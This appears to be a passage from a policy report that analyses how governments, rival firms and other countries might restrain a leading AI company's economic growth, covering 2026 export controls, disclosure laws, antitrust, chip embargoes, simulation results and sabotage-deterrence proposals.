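In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

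Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. The rule applied even to foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

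The department reportedly acted after another American company told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

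On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in daily talks (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls. The department lifted the rest four days later, and Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

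Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company ahead of a release. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

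### Licensing without a licensing law

No statute required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, and it depended on the same officials. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, so those two sources are not independent. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. The administration finished its framework for the voluntary tests in early August but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

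A formal licence would be harder to introduce. As the legal website Just Security points out, the president would need authority from an existing statute or a new one, and courts would quickly block a scheme that had neither. A licensing law could also face a First Amendment challenge, because American courts have treated some computer code as speech. Members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier models, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. A licensing law passed in advance would let officials refuse permission immediately, but a company already doubling its factories every month might finish expanding before Congress voted on one.

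Export controls worked quickly because the department could impose them with a letter to a single company. The department did not consult other agencies first, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that it didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis was new and open to challenge. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also held in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

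Government action with a weak legal basis may still set back a leader in a hurry. The models were unavailable for 19 days, and few lawsuits end that quickly. In Davidson's example, halting the factories for 19 days would make the company fall short, as a month-long strike would. It would finish with about $330 trillion of physical capital, less than the $400 trillion it needs.

The real order stopped customers from using the models but didn't affect any factories. It showed that a large AI company will obey within hours, even when it disagrees. A company that was already indispensable to the government might be less obedient.

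### Models that never leave the company

The executive order's 30 days of access end on a model's planned release date. A model the company never intends to release has no such date, so the company could use it for research indefinitely without offering it to the government. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model could be extraordinarily good at designing steelworks and still fall outside the definition of a covered frontier model.

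Export controls go a little further because they can restrict work inside the company. When the June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, the company would have needed a licence to let them work with Mythos 5, even in its own offices. American employees and any AI agents they supervised could continue working. The more of the company's research AI does, the less such a rule would slow it.

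The government seems to have gone further over cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that the NSA wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to confine any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency.

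The companies did not announce a pause. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied.

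If the reports are right, this is the clearest known case of the American government trying to stop research inside an AI company, rather than the release of a product. VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. But the government learned about the cryptographic weaknesses because the companies reported them. A company that intended to outgrow the world economy would have much less reason to tell the government what it had found.

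### What companies have to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

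The law is poorly suited to detecting an economic takeover. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company could plan to build more factories than the rest of the world without creating such a risk. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models needed fewer. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

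The European Union has a lower threshold and larger fines. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 operations, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a code of practice under which they also describe how they use a model to develop other models.

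But the European duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. Lawyers could argue about whether the duties apply to a model that a company used for years without selling it. The developer could also keep the model out of Europe.

The United States briefly had a broader rule. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supplies, to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, whether or not they planned to release the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could restore the requirement within days, but a threshold based only on training would still not cover a smaller model running the company's factories.

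### Permits and professional rules

Even a company with a perfect secret model needs land for its factories. Local governments decide what may be built on a site, environmental agencies issue air and water permits, and grid operators decide when a large user can connect. These powers apply regardless of what the company's computers do, and a government can use them against a leader without passing a new law.

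Permits take too long for a company that wants to double every month. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, American authorities have up to a year to decide on a large new source of pollution, which is longer than the company in Davidson's example has in total. Officials would therefore have to waive or greatly speed up the normal procedures, and they could stop the company by refusing.

Companies can sometimes build first and get permits later. xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis for about a year before the county gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The same month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres. Both cases suggest that a government that wants the technology will make exceptions, but neither involved anything like a 400-fold expansion, which would need permission in thousands of places.

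Licensing rules for particular professions affect the leader mostly by limiting its revenue. American states allow only licensed doctors to practise medicine and only licensed lawyers to represent clients in court, and changing such rules can take years. The rules can keep an AI company out of a profitable market and delay the money it needs to build its first factories, but they do not prevent it from using the same AI to design robots.

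### How antitrust could help or hurt the leader

Antitrust law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but allows it to grow large by making a better product, so a leader that outproduced everyone might not break the law. A company that used its AI only internally would be especially hard to target, because courts look at a company's power in a market and it would be selling very little.

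Monopoly cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, but he did not set the remedies until September 2025, almost five years after the suit began. In that time, a company that doubled in size every six months would grow about a thousandfold.

Takeovers are easier to stop. American companies have to report large acquisitions in advance and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials review them. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later. This power could prevent a leader from buying a competitor or the only supplier of an essential machine, but not from building its own factories.

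Antitrust law can also protect a leader by making it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' executives' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Customers lose something when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, which is why such agreements are generally suspect under antitrust law.

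The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed. Similar behaviour alone is not normally enough in American courts, and several executives can call for caution without having made a deal. The suit may still discourage companies from discussing how to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

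The legal risk helps a leader that wants to race ahead, because its competitors cannot easily agree to hold back and would need legal advice before combining their computing power to catch up. A leader that wanted to slow down could stop on its own, but asking the others to stop too would be legally risky. Congress could remove that risk by ordering the slowdown itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another.

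### Emergency powers and nationalisation

The government's strongest powers are also among its fastest. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to put defence orders ahead of all others. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, but a president could try to claim much of the leader's computing capacity within days, including the part it uses for its own research.

A government can also take a company over. President Wilson announced on 26 December 1917 that he was taking control of the American railways, and the government was running them two days later. A 1916 law let him do this. President Truman had no such law when he seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, eight weeks later. If a leader's industry doubles every month, an eight-week seizure could decide the outcome even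 if the company wins its case.

A government that nationalised an AI company might find it harder to run than a railway, because officials can seize data centres and model weights but cannot force researchers to stay. But if AI already does most of the research, the government would need fewer researchers, and nationalisation would become easier just as the company became more dangerous. The constitution would also require the government to pay compensation.

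Nationalisation would not necessarily stop one project from outgrowing everyone else. It would replace the company with a state programme, and only other parts of the same state, such as the courts or a legislature that controls the programme's budget, could restrain it. A secret programme can escape even those checks. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee began asking about a huge factory in Washington state, built to make plutonium for the Manhattan Project. The committee dropped its inquiry when the secretary of war told Truman that the project was secret.

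### Whom does regulation slow down?

Regulation can slow the use of AI across the economy while leaving AI research almost untouched. In 2021, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's expectation of gradual, widely shared growth, arguing roughly that laws and bureaucracy might keep AI out of much of the economy, so that output grew slowly while the technology advanced rapidly. People watching economic statistics for a warning would then see it too late, or not at all.

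Rules of this kind could help a leader. A company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubles it every year would overtake everyone else in about 17 years if the others automated enough to double theirs every two years. If regulation kept them from automating that much, it would take about 9 years. To benefit, the company would have to be exempt from the rules, or at least work in fields they do not cover.

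Rules that slow the leader have the opposite effect. If permits and inspections stretch its doubling time from one year to 18 months, while the others still double every two years, the company needs about 52 years to catch up. If they stretch it to two years, the company never catches up. A government that wanted to prevent a takeover would therefore do best to slow the leader's factories and leave everyone else free to use AI. Existing law does roughly the reverse by restricting AI use in hospitals and law firms, although permits apply to everyone who builds.

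In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation. They thought most of the nine were unlikely to be decisive, but they counted the intensity of the regulatory response among the main open questions. They were asking about growth in the whole world, and to prevent that, most large economies would have to restrict AI at the same time, since any country that did not would keep growing. A single company is far easier to stop, because one government can do it.

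### Why might a government hold back?

Davidson thinks a government would have very strong national security reasons to intervene once a company began gaining industrial power that it could turn into military power. He also expects the company to spend its months or years of monopoly fighting that intervention by lobbying hard, defending itself in court and trying to make the government dependent on its services.

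The company's best argument against government interference is rivalry with other countries. The June executive order opens with a promise not to stifle innovation and refers to American "global AI dominance". If American companies always waited 30 days before releasing a model and their Chinese competitors did not, the wait would use up about a third of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best Chinese open-weight model. But the same rivalry might persuade a government to take the company over, so it is a stronger argument against slowing the project than against controlling it.

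Tax revenue is a weaker reason not to block the project, at least at first. If a company made a taxable profit of $10 trillion a year, the 21% American corporate tax would bring in $2.1 trillion, about 40% of all current federal revenue. But firms can deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately. A company that spent everything it earned on machines would pay little corporate tax while it was growing, and the government would collect taxes mainly from its workers and suppliers. The Treasury would lose the most revenue if the government stopped the company after its growth ended, when it would probably be too late to do so.

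Dependence on the leader's AI may be a more serious obstacle. When Lutnick relaxed the June order, the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. He may have chosen them because he trusted them, but they were also the users whose loss of access would most harm the country. A government whose agencies ran on the leader's AI could hardly switch it off without disabling itself. The US government is not yet that dependent. The Defense Department has spent much of 2026 in court trying to have Anthropic treated as a supply-chain risk, which it would not do if it could not manage without the company.

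Companies can also persuade a government that they will restrain themselves. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves. Lobbying can also work against the leader. The June order reportedly began with a warning from another American company, and competitors will always have a reason to send such warnings.

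Those warnings matter because officials know much less about the models than the companies do. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem behind the June order. VandeHei considers the NSA, which specializes in code-breaking and computer security, the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models. It would probably notice a model that could break into banks, but a plan to buy machine-tool factories through ordinary contractors would look like normal business. Officials handling applications for land and electricity would be the most likely to see such a plan first.

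## What could rival companies and other countries do?

Rival companies may notice a dangerous lead before officials do, because they compete with the leader for chips, staff and customers. They could refuse to supply the leader, give away their own models, buy up computing power or pool their research. Other countries have stronger tools, including control over essential machines, but need longer to agree on using them.

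### What could companies do within months?

The fastest response would be to stop supplying the leader with computing power. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its computing power, and its big cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could each switch off their share in hours. This would breach a contract, but the leader might lose its advantage before a court ruled. But a provider that refused alone could lose business worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the other two, and all three could face an antitrust case if they refused together. This tactic would not work against a leader that owned its data centres.

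Releasing an open-weight model also works quickly, because anyone with enough chips can start selling access to it the same week. Suppose a new open-weight model can do three-quarters of the work that Anthropic's customers pay for, and competition halves the price of that work. If customers bought the same amount, Anthropic's run-rate revenue would fall from $81 billion to about $51 billion. The rival that released the model would earn less too, so this tactic suits companies, such as Amazon, that make their money elsewhere. It would hardly hurt a leader that was funded by investors and used its best AI only in its own factories.

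Buying computing power helps rivals mainly if they do it early. New data centres usually take more than a year to build, so within a few months rivals can only compete for capacity that already exists or is nearly finished. The leader may also be able to outbid them. If its software gets three times as much out of each chip, it can afford to pay up to three times as much rent. Rivals that already own chips would have to turn down those offers to keep using them, and their shareholders might object.

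Rivals could gain more by pooling their research. Suppose the leader has 40% of the chips and three followers have 20% each. Together, the followers have one and a half times the leader's research capacity if everyone's software is equally good, but only half if the leader's software is three times as good. In the second case, they would match the leader's capacity if sharing their methods doubled the efficiency of their software. Engineers could exchange model weights and methods within days, but a full merger would take much longer, and competition authorities could block it.

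Within months, rival companies could cut off a leading AI project that depends on them or reduce its income from sales. They have much less leverage over a project with its own chips, money and factories, and would need help from governments.

### Why is a bloc of followers hard to hold together?

Countries outside the United States and China have plenty of talent and money but few chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls them "AI bridge powers" and argues that each must choose between dependency and weakness. If a country buys American or Chinese AI, the seller can raise the price, withhold the best models or end the service. If it refuses, its economy may fall behind. Seven months after the paper came out, the American order against Anthropic cut foreign customers off from the company's best models for 19 days.

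A bloc of countries could refuse to buy the leader's AI, leaving the leader less money to grow with, but each member would be tempted to buy anyway. Suppose the bloc has ten members, and the leader's AI would raise a member's income by 30. Each purchase also strengthens the leader, which costs every member 5 in the long run. A country that buys alone gains 25. If all ten buy, each gains 30 and loses 50, so each ends up 20 worse off. The leader could increase the temptation by offering a discount to the first country to buy.

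The bloc could punish buyers with tariffs, but these would have to cost a buyer more than 25 to work. It could also develop its own AI. If that AI raised each member's income by 27, switching to the leader's AI would add only 3 and still cost the buyer 5, so no member would want to leave. A joint model could therefore hold the bloc together if it were close enough to the best in the world.

Whether followers could build such a model depends mostly on chips. Using Epoch AI's list of known computing clusters in October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues counted the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. The other G7 countries' chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 37 days if they did nothing else. But a project needs far more computing power for experiments and customers than for one training run.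 Powering and cooling 79,000 H100s takes about 110 megawatts, while Anthropic alone planned to have 5,000 megawatts in 2026.

The European Union plans five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips each, by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is weak evidence of how many would join, because it includes those who left home to work for American companies. The gigafactories' chips would also come mainly from American suppliers, so the bloc would still depend on the United States while trying to become independent of it.

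### Could other countries cut off the leader's chips?

Followers also control things the leader needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's best AI chips. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider these supply chains so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

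An embargo would stop the supply of new chips but leave the leader with those it already had. If its stock would otherwise have doubled every year, a four-year embargo would leave it with a sixteenth of the chips it had expected. That would badly hurt a leader that grew slowly, but one that expected to outgrow the world economy within nine months would lose much less, especially if better software was getting more work out of the same chips.

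The leader would also try to replace its suppliers. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography took roughly twenty years to develop. Suppose four-fifths of that time went into thinking and one-fifth into building and testing. If abundant AI labour made the thinking 100 times as fast, development would still take a little over four years. If robots also made the building and testing five times as fast, it would take just under one. Nobody has measured the actual split, but this example suggests that physical work, more than a shortage of engineers, would determine how long an embargo hurt the leader. The leader would then also have to build the chip factories.

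If the leading AI company were American, it could counter an embargo more quickly, because the Netherlands and Taiwan also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, and the United States has used such links for years to influence where the company sells. Both countries also rely on American military protection. They might join an embargo against an American company if Washington wanted to restrain it too, but would find it very hard to act against Washington's wishes.

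### What do today's chip controls show?

The best evidence on how much an embargo can do comes from American controls on China, which trails the leader. On 19 November 2026, BIS, the bureau that runs American export controls, began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are (BIS 2026). It wants to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions by renting chips in other countries.

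The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the US chip rule could slow model releases at two Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and the chip rule could push it into 2027.

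Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models when its weights became public. If every release started that close, Moonshot's newest model would be five months behind on average with a release every six months, and eight months behind with one every twelve. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure close to the eight months, a possible gap of up to nine. So even a severe loss of computing power might add only a few months to a follower's delay. That effect is modest in ordinary times, but it could decide the outcome of a software intelligence explosion.

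Developers also adapt. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model with a new design that the company says lets it match models three or four times as large. Developers can also evade embargoes. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

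Governments also change their policies. In January 2026 the same American bureau loosened its policy and began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that ten months later the bureau was tightening controls again, while American AI companies were restricting Chinese developers' access to their models.

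The new rule affects other followers too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Malaysian company would need a licence to buy chips for a joint project with neighbouring countries, while an American company building in Malaysia might not. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so the leader may end up using chips that a follower can no longer use.

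### How much could denial achieve in RAND's model?

Sytsma used the RAND model of two competing blocs to test whether a follower could still stop a leader from pulling away. He took the simulations in which the leader would become 100 times as rich as the follower within twenty years. As soon as the leader was five times as rich, the follower introduced one of two packages of measures and kept it in place.

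"Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the supplies and infrastructure that the leader needs to expand. In the model, it slows the leader's research, makes hardware shortages more harmful and reduces how much more hardware the leader gets as its income rises. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, certification and government purchasing rules to try to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The leader then sells less and learns less from how its AI is used.

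The results show how often each package kept the gap below 100-fold, and by how many years it delayed the rest:

| Package | Strength | Prevented, with self-improving AI | Prevented, without it | Average delay, with | Average delay, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% | 1.3 | 6.9 |
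| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Strong denial works very well in simulations where the leader's AI does not improve itself, but there are only about 80 of these, compared with more than 1,900 where it does. Across both groups, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in about 15% of cases.

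These percentages depend heavily on how large an effect Sytsma assumed each package would have. Strong denial lowers λx, the rate at which a technology gap feeds on itself, by 0.06. In the simulations with self-improving AI, λx ranges from 0 to 0.5, so in most of them the leader's AI keeps improving itself almost as fast as it would without denial. A package that lowered λx by 0.25 would probably work far better, but nobody knows whether any real embargo could do that.

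Acting earlier helps, particularly against self-improving AI. Strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if the follower starts early, but this share falls quickly as the follower waits. The model measures the gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's wealth and the follower's, and a self-reinforcing gap tends to double repeatedly on this scale. A leader that is 20% richer needs almost five doublings to become 100 times as rich, while one that is already five times as rich needs only one and a half. Measures that slow each doubling therefore have much less time to work if the follower starts late.

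Acting only once a country has grown fivefold relative to everyone else is also very late if the goal is to keep it below half of world output. If it started with a quarter, it would already produce about 62%. But early action is harder to justify, because a small lead may fade by itself and the members of an embargo lose trade from the first day. The model leaves out both the lost trade and the work of forming an alliance.

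### Could the threat of sabotage deter a leader?

Countries that cannot slow a leader by economic means might threaten to disable its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers are already in this position, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to the paper, a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

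Large data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want states to deliberately leave data centres vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them. AI might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing secrets.

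The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as clear limits and certain retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the attack. If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize has to be worth 1,020 to justify an attack. If D doubles, the prize has to be worth 2,020, so the threat of greater damage is a stronger deterrent. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the result does not depend on D. A country that holds back does not make a disaster less likely, because its rival may cause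 the same one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on rivals acting before the project succeeds, not on retaliation, so the leader would have to fear losing the project.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the problem of deciding which advance in AI should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested setting the threshold at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AIs working without people. But companies automate research gradually, so there may be no single step that looks like a reason to attack. Waiting until research is fully automated would also leave very little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years to respond, and that vague threats can still deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a military response, and no rival has tested that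 threshold.

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell who has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a country might mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a real one because it depended on a new algorithm rather than more chips. Suppose one large project in a hundred is a real threat, and an intelligence service detects 90% of the threats but also flags 5% of the harmless projects. About five in six of its alarms would be false. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that a state is supposed to secure them by threatening sabotage, and it needs them to know when to make that threat.

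MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. That limitation matters less when the leader's advantage is temporary. A company three months ahead loses its lead if rivals delay it by three months while continuing their own work. A month's delay would also make the company in Davidson's example fall short, just as a month-long strike would. Delay is less effective against a state programme with a long lead, and rivals might then threaten other targets, which could start a war.

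That danger of escalation is the most serious objection. If each side expects to be attacked as it nears superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja think the race itself creates this danger and that agreed rules would reduce it. They may be right about the source of the danger, but publicly promising to attack also makes it harder for a government to back down after a false alarm.

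Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, is less suited to an economic lead than a military one. Automated AI research may happen in a few large data centres, but the growth that follows would take place in thousands of factories, many of them in countries that profit from them. A threat against the research would have to succeed before anyone could see the economic results. If the leader were a company, its home government might treat an attack on its property there as an act of war, even if that government had been trying to restrain the company.

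Researchers at RAND have proposed less dangerous alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that neither side gains much by striking early. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Followers could build similar resilience in trade by keeping spare chips and ready-to-use open-weight models in case the leader cuts them off.

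### What could the leader and the followers agree on?

A joint project would end the contest if the leader took part. Abecassis and colleagues propose one for the followers only, citing the research centre CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access to the models, possibly in proportion to what they gave. The members' governments would supervise the project, but its managers could act without every government's permission.

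Airbus shows that such a venture can succeed but can take decades. European governments launched it around 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. A joint AI project could start faster by renting chips and copying known methods, but it probably couldn't catch up if it began after a software intelligence explosion. If every major power joined, the project might itself outgrow everyone outside it. Its members would then have to rely on its voting rules to keep any one of them from taking control.

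Profit-sharing would let the leader keep its project and give rivals a reason to accept it. If they received half of the new industry, the leader could never outgrow them. But the leader could break a promise of future payments once it no longer needed its rivals. They would be safer if they received voting shares from the start, or if the leader built half of the new factories on their territory, where their own governments could protect them. They would have to obtain these terms while the leader still needed their machines and materials.

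Under a verified limit, all sides would agree not to develop AI beyond a certain point and let the others check that they comply. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such an agreement is in the interest of states that fear superintelligence, because racing towards it risks war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home. The paper describes this as a trust dilemma. Suppose each of two countries values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2 and holding back alone at 1. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too, and inspections can provide that confidence. But if racing alone is worth 5, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so the agreement needs penalties as well as inspections.

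*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses a model of two states to show how self-interest could lead to a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues are more doubtful about a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

The case for restraint is weaker when the goal is economic. Katzke and Futerman assume that a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect because it would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. A project that set out to outgrow the world economy would be hard to separate from either, since its models might design both machine tools and better models on the same chips. MIRI would prefer limits on chip production or on how much computing power anyone may gather in one place. Inspectors could check those limits much more easily, but the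 limits would also hold back companies that only wanted to run chatbots.
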